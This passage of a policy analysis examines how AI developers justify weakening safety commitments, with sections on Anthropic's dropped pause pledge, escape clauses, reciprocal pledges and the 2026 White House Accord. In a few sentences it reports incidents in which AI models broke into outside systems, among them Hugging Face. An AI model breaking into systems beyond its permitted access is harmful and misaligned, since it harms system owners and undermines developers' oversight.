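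Both studies are old, and regulators have since asked for better explanations. The comparison with agencies is also imperfect, because an agency that reverses a major rule can expect well-funded opponents to sue. But the threat of a lawsuit is much of the reason agencies explain their decisions carefully. A company whose stockholders are content with its profits can expect few questions about a paragraph in its annual report.

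### What AI developers have to explain now

Three texts oblige AI developers to give reasons when they change their safety frameworks.

| | Seoul commitments | California's SB 53 | European code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the developer must provide | Public updates on changes in its approach, "including their reasons" | The changed framework and "a justification", if the change is material | A changelog describing "how and why" it changed the framework |
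| Deadline | None | 30 days to publish | Five business days to give regulators access |
| Sanction | None | Up to $1 million per violation | Fines for breaching the AI Act, of up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Who judges the reasons? | Nobody | Nobody, unless they are false or misleading | The European AI Office can, mostly in private |

The first is a voluntary pledge that sixteen companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta, made at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, according to the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). More had joined by February 2025, when the UK government last updated its page on the commitments. A company could meet the duty to explain by publishing a single sentence years late.

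SB 53, in force since the start of 2026 (Davis Wright Tremaine, *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law*, 2025), is firmer about timing. The duty applies to developers of the largest models with more than $500 million in annual revenue. But the law does not define a "material modification" (DLA Piper, 2025), so the developer first decides whether it owes an explanation. The law also sets no standard for a good justification. Its strongest tool is a separate ban on materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how the developer manages it, with an exception for statements made reasonably and in good faith (California Legislature, *California SB 53*, 2025). The state attorney general could therefore sue a developer for inventing a reason, but probably not for giving a weak one.

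California legislators had considered more outside scrutiny. An earlier version of the bill would have required yearly audits, from 2030, of whether developers followed their own safety protocols, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. The committee (2025) later recorded that legislators had removed the audits in response to opponents' concerns. Legislators also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, according to a legislative analysis. The audits would have covered compliance rather than the reasons for a change, but auditors would at least have had to read both the old and new text.

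The European *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio et al., 2025) comes closest to having a real reviewer. A signatory must give an unredacted copy of each update to its framework to the AI Office, the European Commission's AI regulator. The framework must also remain at least "state-of-the-art", so the Office can question the content of a change as well as the explanation for it. The public may see much less, because signatories have to publish only a summary, and only as far as this is necessary to assess or reduce the risks (*Safety & Security Chapter*, the Future of Life Institute's reproduction of the code).

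The code is voluntary. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists Anthropic, OpenAI and Google among the signatories, but not Meta. Signing it is one way to show compliance with the AI Act, which is compulsory, and the fines are for breaching the Act. The AI Office also needs staff who can judge the quality of an explanation. When the code came out, the experts who led the drafting of its safety chapter urged the Commission to expand the Office's AI safety unit to 100 staff.

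These duties required little of Anthropic when it dropped its pause pledge in February 2026. The Commission could not enforce the AI Act against developers of general-purpose models until 2 August 2026 (Future of Life Institute, *Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025). Anthropic had published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for its legal obligations, so it could argue that changing its Responsible Scaling Policy did not trigger California's SB 53. That is debatable because the law defines a framework broadly, but Anthropic published its reasons on the day of the change anyway, well within the law's 30-day limit.

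### The test applied to the pause pledge

Suppose a reviewer had put the five questions to Anthropic's announcement of 24 February.

Anthropic was open about making a major revision, but less clear about what it was giving up. The announcement never uses the word "pause" and describes the change as separating the company's own plans from its recommendations for the industry. Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, was plainer in his own post. Williams and Freund quote him as calling the move away from "implied unilateral commitments" to pause the biggest change in the new version, although critics dispute that the commitment was only implied. Anthropic's best defense is that the new policy itself discusses pausing and states which measures the company will no longer promise to take alone. Courts accept an imperfect explanation if they can reasonably follow the agency's reasoning, so Anthropic would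 probably meet that standard. But many people who read only the announcement would have missed the main point.

Anthropic's reasons for the new policy would pass review more easily. The weakest is that thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous. Ambiguity is a reason to write better thresholds, and Anthropic reported that it had applied the stricter safeguards when it was unsure whether a model had crossed one. Its best reason is that a company pausing alone would fall behind less careful rivals. Nobody can test that prediction unless a company pauses alone. In *Fox*, the Court accepted a plausible prediction without data because it would not demand evidence that nobody could obtain. A reviewer who thought Anthropic was wrong would still have to accept this as a good reason.

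Anthropic answered the third question most carefully. It listed four things it had hoped for in 2023 and assessed each one, giving more detail than most companies do when they retreat from a commitment. It concluded that the policy had pushed its staff to build better safeguards, and that OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted similar frameworks within months. But reaching a threshold had not persuaded others of the danger, and governments had moved slowly.

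Anthropic quoted a RAND report on what is not currently possible, but the remark was about Security Level 5, RAND's top tier. According to Williams and Freund, the security standard that Anthropic moved to its list of industry recommendations was Level 4. The difficulty of Level 5 does not show that Level 4 was unachievable. Anthropic could reply that it quoted RAND only to illustrate the scale of the problem, and that it had not yet defined its own highest safety level. But a reviewer would have asked for evidence about Level 4. The announcement also does not mention Anthropic's 2023 promise to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause, and a reviewer would have asked about that too.

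The fourth question is harder for Anthropic. In its announcement, the company considers one alternative, defining the higher levels so loosely that it could easily comply, and sensibly rejects it as contrary to the policy's purpose. It does not discuss the old policy's exception for cases where rivals went ahead without equivalent safeguards, although that was almost exactly the situation it gave as its reason for dropping the pledge. The agency in *State Farm* had also overlooked an option already in its own rule.

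Probably the best answer comes from Williams and Freund, who argue that dropping the pledge openly was better than using the exit. Using the exit would have required Anthropic to argue that its own models added little to the danger, and it would have been tempted to argue this even if it was untrue. Anthropic could add that its change was partly narrower, since it still promises to delay in some situations. These arguments are respectable, but a court judges an agency on the reasons it gave at the time, so by that standard an argument that outside analysts made afterward would not count. Williams and Freund also suggest easy measures that the company could have added, such as minimum staffing for its safety goals or a board vote before releasing very capable models.

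The announcement does not address reliance, although some employees had joined because of the pledge and some legislators may have been more patient because of it. Anthropic's best answer is that it always described the policy as a living document, so nobody should have counted on any part of it. It could cite the e-cigarette case. Gibson Dunn's *Supreme Court Upholds FDA’s Denial Of Marketing Authorization For Flavored E-Cigarettes* (2025) reports that the justices held that a belief about how an agency will probably use its enforcement discretion is not a serious reliance interest. But the government made a similar argument in *Regents*, based on the program's founding memo, which stated that it gave nobody any rights. The Court replied that this might weaken people's reliance, but that the department still had to consider that reliance.

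A judge applying these standards would probably have sent the decision back because of the last two questions. Anthropic could then have adopted the same policy after adding a page on the old exit and the people who had relied on the pledge.

### Giving the duty a reviewer

A developer could create such a reviewer by contract or in its charter. The reviewer, perhaps a retired judge with a technical adviser, could only return an explanation that left any of the five questions unanswered. The old text would stay in force until the company had answered them all. The reviewer would not have to decide whether pausing was wise or measure how dangerous a model was, so the job would be much easier to fill than an outside approver's. Someone who knew little about AI could have noticed that Anthropic cited Level 5 to justify dropping Level 4.

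The duty would rarely stop a company that was determined to drop a commitment. As with the 90-day waiting period, the company would only have to pause a little longer first. If it took two months to fix a rejected explanation, it would lose another 5 units in the first section's example, too little to change its decision. The duty would be more effective against a change that the company could not defend in public, because its managers would have to either sign a bad argument or abandon the change.

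Like deception law, such a duty would also give companies a reason to promise less. The FDA won most of its case because it had committed to so little. Similarly, a developer whose framework says only that it "may" run a test never has to explain why it stopped. A reviewer can do nothing about a promise that was vague from the start, but the contract could at least require the developer to explain any change from "will" to "may".

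Written reasons can also give people grounds to challenge a weakened commitment later. Anthropic justified dropping the pledge partly on the grounds that governments were slow and rivals would not stop. If Congress passed a strong law, or the leading developers agreed to slow down together, much of that justification would disappear, but nothing obliges Anthropic to reconsider. American agencies must accept petitions to issue, amend or repeal a rule, and must briefly state their grounds if they refuse. A developer could give its employees and trustees the same right to petition, and promise to publish an answer within 60 days whenever they showed that a reason for an earlier weakening no longer held.

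## Conditions for relaxing a commitment, published in advance

If a company gives its reasons for weakening a commitment only after deciding to do so, it can pick whichever reason looks best at the time. It has less choice if it published, along with the original commitment, what evidence would justify loosening it. Anyone can then check whether that evidence has appeared. Such a term is an *escape clause*, which states in advance when the company may set a commitment aside and what it must give up to do so.

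Safety frameworks already use published conditions to impose duties. Holden Karnofsky, who later led Anthropic's rewrite of its safety framework, described the pattern in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024): if a model has a certain dangerous ability, the developer must have certain safeguards in place, and it will delay the model if they are not ready. An escape clause uses the same form to lift a duty. According to thezvi, by 2026 Karnofsky held that Anthropic's earlier strategy of specific commitments had been a mistake.

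### Danger, safeguards and rivals

A developer may want to loosen a commitment because the danger turned out to be smaller than it feared. Suppose it blocks a model's answers about viruses in case they help an amateur make a weapon. It could promise to lift the block only if outside researchers gave 50 novices the unblocked model and another 50 only the internet, and found no significant difference in how many completed the key laboratory steps. This condition is too weak, because if the model doubled the success rate from 10 to 20 percent, a trial of this size would miss the difference more than two-thirds of the time. A developer that wants to find no danger could take advantage of this by running a small trial, so the condition should require one large enough to rule out an increase of a stated size.

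Conditions about safeguards are easier to check, because an evaluator can attack the old safeguard and its replacement side by side. Under its 2026 policy, for example, Anthropic may change the details of its Level 3 protections as long as the new measures are equally or more robust, and the filters that screen requests and answers must be at least as strong as its first ones. Anthropic also says it will "strive to avoid" making its safety roadmap less ambitious simply because it cannot meet the goals.

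Some conditions let a developer relax a commitment because of what its rivals do. The developer's own model is as dangerous as before, but the developer argues that holding back no longer makes the world safer because someone else has gone ahead. Outsiders will find this kind of condition the hardest to check, since it depends on what several companies are doing in secret. The developer also has a commercial interest in finding that the condition has been met.

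### Lohmann's model of a costly override

In *Optimal Commitment in Monetary Policy* (1992), the economist Susanne Lohmann examined how difficult it should be to escape a commitment. She started from a government's temptation to create a little unexpected inflation to raise employment. People come to expect the inflation, so the country ends up with higher inflation and no extra jobs. Kenneth Rogoff had proposed in 1985 that the government hand monetary policy to a central banker who dislikes inflation more than it does. This banker resists the everyday temptation but also does too little when a severe shock hits the economy.

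In Lohmann's model, the government can overrule the banker but takes a fixed loss, *c*, for doing so. Let *B* be the government's loss if the banker's policy stands, and *G* its loss under the policy it would choose itself. The government overrules the banker when *B* − *G* is greater than *c*. This gap grows with the size of the shock, so the government would accept the banker's policy in ordinary years but not in a crisis. The banker foresees this and, in a crisis, moves policy toward the government's choice just enough to avoid being overruled. Lohmann showed that the best value of *c* is positive but finite.

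Canada has had an arrangement like this since 1967. The finance minister can direct the Bank of Canada to follow a particular policy, but the directive must be written and specific, cover a stated period and be published immediately. No minister has issued one. Lohmann's model predicts this, but it would also happen if ministers found the power too embarrassing to use.

The same reasoning applies to a duty to pause. Suppose that in nine out of ten cases where the duty applies, the developer's rivals are about as careful as it is. Going ahead would then do the public 50 units of harm, while the developer would lose 30 units by pausing. In the tenth case, a reckless rival is about to overtake the developer. The developer would then lose 60 units by pausing, and the public would suffer 100 units of harm because the rival would set the pace. The developer can set the duty aside by accepting a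 fixed loss.

| Cost of setting the duty aside | What the developer does | Average harm to the public |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | Never pauses | 0.9 × 50 = 45 |
| 45 | Pauses except in the emergency | 0 |
| 80 | Always pauses | 0.1 × 100 = 10 |

If the penalty for breaking the rule is 8, the loss of reputation in the first section's example, the rule has no effect. A penalty of 80 makes the rule harmful in the rare emergency. Anything between 30 and 60 works. With these numbers, setting the penalty too high does much less damage than setting it too low, but only because emergencies are rare. If they made up more than a third of cases, the public would be better off with no rule than with an unbreakable one. Much of the disagreement about Anthropic's pause pledge is about how common that emergency will be.

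The example also assumes that the developer loses more by pausing in an emergency than at other times. Lohmann could assume something similar, because a government suffers politically from a deep recession. But a developer might lose more from an ordinary pause. If customers were waiting for the model and an ordinary pause lost the developer 70 units, no price would work, because any price high enough to stop it from using the clause in ordinary cases would also stop it in the emergency, where it has only 60 to lose. The clause would then need a condition as well as a price, so that the developer could not pay to escape the commitment in an ordinary case.

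### The Federal Reserve and the Bank of England

Two central banks have tried publishing such a condition as a single number. Both had cut interest rates almost to zero after the financial crisis and wanted borrowers to believe that rates would stay low. In December 2012 the US Federal Reserve said it expected to keep them there at least as long as unemployment was above 6.5 percent, provided forecast inflation stayed at or below 2.5 percent and the public's long-term expectations of inflation stayed stable. In August 2013 the Bank of England said it would not raise rates until unemployment had fallen to 7 percent, with exceptions for inflation and financial stability.

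Unemployment was 7.7 percent in the United States and 7.8 percent in Britain when the two banks made these statements. The Federal Reserve expected unemployment to reach its threshold around the middle of 2015, and the Bank of England expected the same in about 2016, but unemployment fell much faster. The Bank of England replaced its threshold in February 2014, after six months, when the rate was 7.1 percent. The Federal Reserve dropped its threshold a month later, when the rate was 6.7 percent.

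The Federal Reserve did not raise rates until December 2015, and the Bank of England waited until November 2017. Neither broke its commitment, because both had said only that they would reconsider rates when unemployment reached the threshold, not that they would have to raise them. But the unemployment rate no longer indicated what the banks had expected it to. Some Americans had dropped out of the unemployment count because they had stopped looking for work, and in Britain employment was growing while pay and productivity stayed weak.

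A safety condition could fail in the same way. A model's score on a test of dangerous knowledge might fall because its developer trained it to refuse the questions, even though a determined user could still get the answers. Like the central banks, the developer should therefore treat a met condition as permission to review a duty, not as an automatic release from it.

National statistical agencies measured unemployment, and neither central bank could adjust the figures. AI developers lack this advantage. Anthropic judges for itself whether it has reached its threshold for automated AI research. One test is whether AI progress runs at double a baseline rate. In Anthropic's example, if a year of progress at the baseline rate would multiply effective scale by 9, a year at double that rate would multiply it by about 81. The company must also judge how much of the increase comes from automation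 rather than extra staff or computing power. No outside agency publishes these figures, and the company has an interest in the answer. METR and Anthropic looked at much the same data in 2026 and still disagreed about whether models might have crossed the threshold.

### Escape clauses in budget rules

Governments that limit their own borrowing usually allow exceptions for emergencies, and their experience shows that it matters a great deal who decides what counts as an emergency. A 1990 American law capped much federal spending but exempted anything that the president and Congress both designated an emergency, a term the law did not define. For the 2000 budget year, they designated about $4.5 billion for the census as emergency spending, though the Constitution requires a census every ten years.

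Germany's constitution has a stricter clause, which lets the federal government exceed its borrowing limit only in a natural disaster or an unusual emergency beyond its control. A majority of all members of parliament must agree, and they must adopt a repayment plan. Parliament used the clause during the pandemic. The government then moved €60 billion of unused emergency borrowing rights into a climate fund. In November 2023 the Federal Constitutional Court struck this down, because the government had not adequately explained how the spending related to the pandemic and was not allowed to save emergency borrowing for later years.

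The court stopped the government from applying the emergency clause too broadly, but it could not prevent politicians from changing the rule. In March 2025, two-thirds majorities in both chambers amended the constitution to exempt much defense spending and allow a €500 billion infrastructure fund.

Emergencies can also last longer than expected. The European Union suspended its budget rules for the first time in March 2020, under a clause for severe economic downturns. It extended the suspension when Russia invaded Ukraine, and restored the rules only at the end of 2023. The clause set no test for when a suspension had to end.

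The statistical evidence for escape clauses is weak. *Flexible Fiscal Rules and Countercyclical Fiscal Policy* (Guerguil, Mandon and Tapsoba, 2017) compared countries with different kinds of budget rules. Adding an escape clause did not seem to affect whether a government's spending rose in bad times and fell in good ones. The study did not measure whether rules with escape clauses last longer, which matters more for a safety commitment. Germany's case suggests that an escape clause does more to protect a rule when an independent judge can block its use.

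### What Anthropic and OpenAI have published about rivals

Anthropic's current policy, version 3.4, has an appendix of commitments that depend on competitors. OpenAI's clause is in its safety framework, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025). According to Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026), OpenAI was rewriting that document in August 2026, but on 1 September OpenAI's *Path to Astra* still linked to the announcement of the April 2025 version.

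| | Anthropic, if it is ahead | Anthropic, if its rivals are careful | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | It has, or will imminently have, a "highly capable" model, and no competitor soon will | Every competitor that has such a model, or soon will, can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained | Another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards |
| Effect | It must delay until it can make that case or loses its lead | It must match its competitors' level of safety, delaying if necessary | It may lower its own requirements |
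| Judge | Its executives | Its executives | Its leadership, whose decision the board can reverse |
| Proof | "Clear evidence" about competitors | "Strong evidence" about competitors | Rigorous confirmation that the risks have changed, and an assessment that the adjustment does not meaningfully add to them |
| Notice | No separate notice | No separate notice | Public acknowledgment, with no minimum period |

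Anthropic also promises to make a significant effort to match any much better safeguard that a competitor has adopted, if it could do so at similar cost. It does not promise to delay a model while it catches up.

Anthropic's appendix reverses the ordinary escape clause. Under the 2025 policy, Anthropic's duty applied unless a rival had gone ahead, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards, so missing information left the duty in force. Under the current policy, Anthropic has no duty to delay unless it has good evidence that it is well ahead or that its rivals are careful. It concedes that often "we will not have enough information to determine that the relevant scenario applies," and in those cases it is free to continue.

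The two situations also leave a gap between them. Suppose three competitors are about to have highly capable models, two with excellent safeguards and one with almost none. Anthropic would have no duty to delay, because it is not in the lead and one of its competitors is careless.

By November 2026, Anthropic may already have met the first half of the condition about being ahead. A model is "highly capable" if Anthropic concludes that it crosses the threshold for automated research. On 10 November the company told investors that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models. Zinner (2026) points out in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that a day earlier Anthropic had judged that its newest released model did not meet it, "though this assessment is uncertain." Both statements can be true, but the appendix also covers a model that the company will imminently develop,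 so one of the expected models may qualify.

*Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Amodei, explaining Anthropic's six-week training delay, wrote that the leading American companies are "rarely more than a few months apart". If so, Anthropic probably lacked clear evidence that no competitor would soon have a comparable model. Without that evidence, its policy left it free to continue training unless it had strong evidence that all of those competitors were careful, but it delayed anyway.

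In the same essay, Amodei gave a much broader condition for stopping. He believes Anthropic can build AI safely, and wrote that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop." He may well be sincere, but the condition is a change in the company's own beliefs, so outsiders cannot check against evidence whether it has been met.

OpenAI's trigger is better in one respect, because a release is a public event, whereas Anthropic has to predict what its competitors will soon develop. OpenAI also commits to keeping its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. But its clause sets no date or condition for restoring the original requirements, so a temporary lapse by a rival could lower them permanently.

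### Whether one lapse releases everyone

Critics objected to OpenAI's clause as soon as it appeared (Fortune, 2025). They included Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on dangers from AI. The obvious worry is that if every developer had such a clause, one company's lapse would release all the others.

Suppose five developers have safeguards that each rate 8 out of 10, and one drops to 3. If the other four have clauses like OpenAI's, each may drop to 4 and still be more protective than the first. Suppose also that the original lapse raised the yearly chance of a catastrophe from 1 percent to 3 percent, and that each further drop adds half a percentage point. Each of the four can honestly conclude that its own half point does not meaningfully increase the overall risk, even though together they add two points, as much as the original lapse.

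Developers would also be under pressure to use the clause. According to Constantin's report, the monitoring that OpenAI introduced in 2026 adds about 20 percent computing overhead. A rival that releases a similar model without such monitoring can use that computing power for other work. OpenAI would then have a commercial reason to find that the rival's safeguards were not comparable, and little reason to help the rival improve them.

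Defenders of these clauses reply that a developer will drop an impossible promise anyway. Williams and Freund consider the worry that other companies may use Anthropic's retreat as an excuse to weaken their own policies, but answer that an honest policy is better than a promise Anthropic would not keep. In the example above, a developer without an escape clause might rewrite its whole framework, and the public would lose the requirement to stay above the rival's level.

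Anthropic's history only partly supports publishing exit conditions in advance. Its 2025 policy let the company relax its commitment if rivals were careless, but the company dropped the entire pledge anyway. Still, Anthropic admitted that the situation it feared had "not yet arisen", and because it had published the exit condition, readers could see that the condition had not been met. The company therefore had to change the rule openly instead of claiming an exception, and people could judge it as a rule change.

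A developer could keep an exit for rivals and still limit the damage from one company's lapse. It could adopt four terms:

1. The developer names the rival's system and the safeguard that it lacks, and relaxes only its own version of that safeguard.
2. It assesses the added risk as if every developer with a similar clause made the same adjustment.
3. An outside evaluator confirms that the rival's safeguards are not comparable.
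4. The original requirement returns after 90 days unless the developer publishes fresh evidence.

The second term would make each of the four developers in the example count two percentage points instead of half a point, which is much harder to dismiss. For the third term, METR could compare safeguards that Anthropic and OpenAI will not show each other, since it already has agreements with both, but both would have to allow it to use what it learned for this purpose. It could say less about a Chinese developer, or any other developer that has not given it access. The fourth term comes from Canada's time-limited directive and would prevent a repeat of the European Union's long suspension.

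These terms would still let a developer respond to a truly reckless rival, but the response might come too late, because confirming what safeguards another company uses could take weeks. The developer could shorten that time by agreeing on the evaluator and the method beforehand, since it can predict what it will need to find out even without knowing which rival will act recklessly.

Anthropic will soon have two chances to publish conditions of its own. It plans a policy framework on the pace of AI development by 15 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026). It has said it will also wait 14 days after training each model that "advances the frontier" before using that model for research on improving later ones. Lotz reports that this wait is experimental. Before the first wait begins, the company could publish the findings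 that would lead it to lengthen, shorten or abandon the 14-day period.

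## Reciprocal and industry-wide commitments

Some of the duties to delay in Anthropic's safety policy depend on its competitors, but those competitors have promised nothing in return. In a *reciprocal commitment*, each company promises to hold back as long as the others do. This would answer Anthropic's main reason for dropping its pause pledge, that a company pausing alone would fall behind less careful rivals. Whether such promises hold depends mostly on what a company could gain by breaking its promise while the others kept theirs.

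### Two games

Suppose two developers, A and B, must each decide whether to restrain their training of dangerous models or race ahead. In each cell, the first number is A's payoff and the second is B's.

| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 10, 10 | 0, 8 |
| **A races** | 8, 0 | 4, 4 |

If B restrains, A gets 10 by restraining and only 8 by racing, so it restrains too. Game theorists call this an *assurance game*, because each company will keep its promise if it is sure enough that the other will. With these numbers, A needs to think there is more than a two-thirds chance that B will restrain. Such confidence is harder to reach as the number of companies grows. If A has five rivals, each 90 percent likely to hold back, the chance that all five do is only 59 percent. If a single defector would spoil the deal, that is below the two-thirds A needs, so A will race, although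 every company would have preferred restraint.

The second game changes one number. A company that races while the other restrains now gets 15 instead of 8.

| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 10, 10 | 0, 15 |
| **A races** | 15, 0 | 4, 4 |

This is a *prisoner's dilemma*. A does better by racing whether or not B races, and the same is true for B, so both race and get 4 when they could have had 10. Exchanging promises doesn't change this, because each company still gains by breaking its own.

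Monitoring and penalties can turn the second game into the first. If an inspector has a 50 percent chance of catching a company that secretly races while the other keeps its word, and a company that is caught forfeits 14 units, the expected payoff from cheating falls from 15 to 8, as in the first table. If the chance of being caught were only 20 percent, the expected payoff would be 12.2, and the company would still do better by cheating.

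Repeated dealing can have the same effect without an inspector's fine. Suppose the companies face this choice every few months, and A will hold back until it catches B racing, then race forever. If B cheats, it gets 15 once and 4 in every later round, instead of 10 every round. B will keep its promise if the chance of another round is always at least about 45 percent. If A takes two rounds to notice the cheating, that chance has to be at least about 67 percent, so slow detection makes the deal harder to sustain.

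Repeated interaction enforces reciprocal commitments poorly if a developer believes its next model will put it permanently ahead, as a developer close to automating its own research might well believe. Such a developer has little reason to fear what its rivals will do in the next round.

Nobody knows which table describes the AI industry, and the companies may disagree about it. An executive who expects a careless race to end in disaster will think the first table applies, while one who thinks the danger is exaggerated will choose the second. A deal without penalties can fail if even one important company believes the second table applies.

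### Chemical makers and nuclear operators

In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Four years later the American chemical industry's trade association adopted Responsible Care, a set of codes on pollution and safety that every member had to accept. At first the program had no outside inspections and no explicit penalties for members that ignored the codes.

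King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, compared toxic emissions from members' plants with those from other chemical companies' plants. Companies that polluted more were more likely to join, and members then improved more slowly than non-members. In 2013, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger corrected more carefully for which companies chose to join and found that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by about 16 percent. But in a companion study, they found that membership cut accidents by about two-thirds. Members seem to have followed the parts of the program that were in their own interest, since an accident damages the company's own plant while pollution mostly harms the neighbors.

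American nuclear operators did much better. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in March 1979, they founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, and every company running a reactor joined. *Hostages of Each Other* (Rees, 1994) describes the institute. Its teams, which included staff on loan from other operators, inspected and graded each plant every year or two. The public did not see the grades, but the institute's president presented them at a meeting of the chief executives, so the head of a badly run plant was embarrassed in front of his peers. The industry's mutual insurer also began to base its premiums partly on the grades.

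Embarrassment was not always enough. The institute criticized the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years with little result. In 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission shut the plant after learning that control room operators had been sleeping on duty. The institute's president then wrote to the owner's board, blaming the company's top managers, who soon left. Rees concludes that the industry's self-policing depended on a regulator in the background that could close a plant.

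Automatic emergency shutdowns fell from about seven per reactor in 1980 to one or two a year by the early 1990s. The institute deserves only part of the credit, because the regulator also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island.

The nuclear institute could inspect its members' plants, and members that ignored it risked losing money or their licenses. Cooperation was also easier for the operators because most were regional monopolies, so one that closed a reactor for repairs or shared its methods did not lose customers to another. They also believed that one more serious accident anywhere might shut down the whole industry, which is why Rees called them hostages of each other.

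AI developers share that fear to some extent. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, Amodei wrote that every frontier company should act as if the incident had happened to it. Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that Anthropic and Meta had disclosed their own testing incidents. But AI developers compete for the same customers, and their training methods are among their most valuable secrets. They would be unlikely to admit inspectors on loan from rivals, so an AI version of the institute would need its own staff.

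### Four pledges

AI companies have made four prominent joint pledges since 2023.

| Pledge | Signatories | Main duties | Who checks | Exit or change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments, 2023 | 16 companies, the last in July 2024 | Eight, including testing models, securing them against theft and reporting their limits | Nobody | Last until regulation covers the same issues |
| Seoul commitments, 2024 | 16 companies at first | Publish danger thresholds, and do not develop or deploy a model that cannot be kept below them | Each company reports on itself | Approach may change, with public reasons |
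| White House Accord, September 2026 | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia | Internal controls, an internal checking team, an outside assessment and a board committee | An auditor or evaluator that each company chooses | No exit terms, and no legal force |
| Paris Call, November 2026 | Six countries and ten companies | Outside testing and shared alerts about serious incidents | Outside testers, "where appropriate" | A declaration, so signatories can stop following it |

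The 2023 commitments have the longest record. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues) split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions and looked for public evidence that, by the end of 2024, each company had done what it promised. The average score was 54 percent, with OpenAI at 83 percent and Apple at 13 percent. Companies did worst on preventing the theft of *model weights*, the numbers that make up a trained model. They averaged 17 percent on this, and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero.

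The scores measure what companies disclosed, which may differ from what they did. Only one of the eight commitments required public reporting, and a company may have good reasons to keep its defenses against theft secret. Apple had less than six months between signing and the cutoff. Some commitments were also a poor fit for a few signatories, which hardly developed models of their own and had few weights to protect. The six highest scorers all belonged to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry safety group, but they were also among the largest developers and had the most to publish.

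The study also cannot show how much of this the companies would have done anyway. Wang and colleagues recommend that future signatories publish a report on what they did for each promise, for example six months after signing. That would make comparison much easier, though a report alone would not penalize a company that had done nothing.

The Seoul commitments contain the strongest promise of the four. Signatories agreed that "in the extreme" they would not develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below their thresholds. The UK and South Korean governments got a Chinese developer, Zhipu.ai, to sign, along with companies from France, Canada, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates. But each company sets its own thresholds, so two signatories can both comply while accepting very different levels of risk.

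Compliance with the Seoul commitments has been uneven. Each signatory was supposed to publish a safety framework before the Paris summit of February 2025, and several missed the deadline. xAI published a draft in time and promised a final version within three months, but published it after about six. In March 2025 Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks before it published a safety report on the model. Sixty British legislators later accused Google of breaking its Seoul promises, which it denied.

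Anthropic was also a signatory to the Seoul commitments when it dropped its own pause pledge in February 2026. It could argue that it still complied, because signatories may change their approach if they publicly explain why. The sixteen companies had made the same promise at the same time, but to the public rather than to one another. A signatory that disputed Anthropic's compliance had no procedure for complaining under the commitments and was still bound by its own duties.

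The newest of the four is the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft signed on 9 November 2026. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) reports that it sets no deadlines or common limits on risk. France and Canada signed, but the United States, China, Google and Meta did not. The shared alerts could still be useful if companies send them promptly, since a developer that learns how another's models escaped can check for the same weakness. The Call is less than a month old, so there is no record of compliance yet.

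### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

President Trump and the heads of six companies signed the Accord on 29 September 2026, after a series of incidents in which AI models broke into outside systems. Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the companies' "self-policing" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). Mark Zuckerberg, who signed for Meta, described it as "a start" that the whole industry could agree to (The Hitavada, 2026, *Tech giants vow to safeguard ‘super intelligence’*). But Microsoft and Amazon, which had joined the first round of White House commitments in 2023, did not sign.

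The Accord's four layers of controls don't require any company to slow down, but they provide some of the monitoring that a reciprocal promise to slow down would need. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to update their safety standards. They acknowledged that it might make sense to turn the controls into law, but said they were committed to them either way, according to webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026).

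The government has pressed the companies to carry out the Accord. In October it set up a task force, which told AI developers to report incidents (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). On 3 December the companies agreed to hire an external auditor, form their internal teams and announce a timetable for technical controls by the end of the month. They must have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027. They also made a softer promise that each company "will aim to" have a board committee review its compliance by the same date (The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*). The auditors have no deadline to finish (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*).

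The larger gap is that the Accord does not define who is qualified to audit or what makes an auditor independent, an objection Desai (2026) raises in *Schellman CEO*. A company could hire the firm that helped design its controls, or keep its riskiest systems outside the audit. Desai runs a company that sells such audits and would gain from stricter rules, but the objection is sound. If each company chooses its own auditor and standards, its rivals can learn little from a good report about whether it is being as careful as they are.

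The companies could fix much of this at their regular meetings by agreeing on one set of criteria and having the auditors present each company's results to all the chief executives, as the nuclear institute's president did. The task force could attend, but it would still need a penalty it could threaten to impose, which the Accord doesn't provide.

### Proposals to pace the frontier

Amodei went further in September 2026 and proposed a three-step plan to slow the growth of AI abilities so that safety work could keep up. Anthropic took the first step alone by admitting embedded evaluators. The second step was for companies in democratic countries to agree on common safety standards and on limits on the rate of unchecked progress. The third was for their governments to seek an agreement with authoritarian states, as far as they could verify it.

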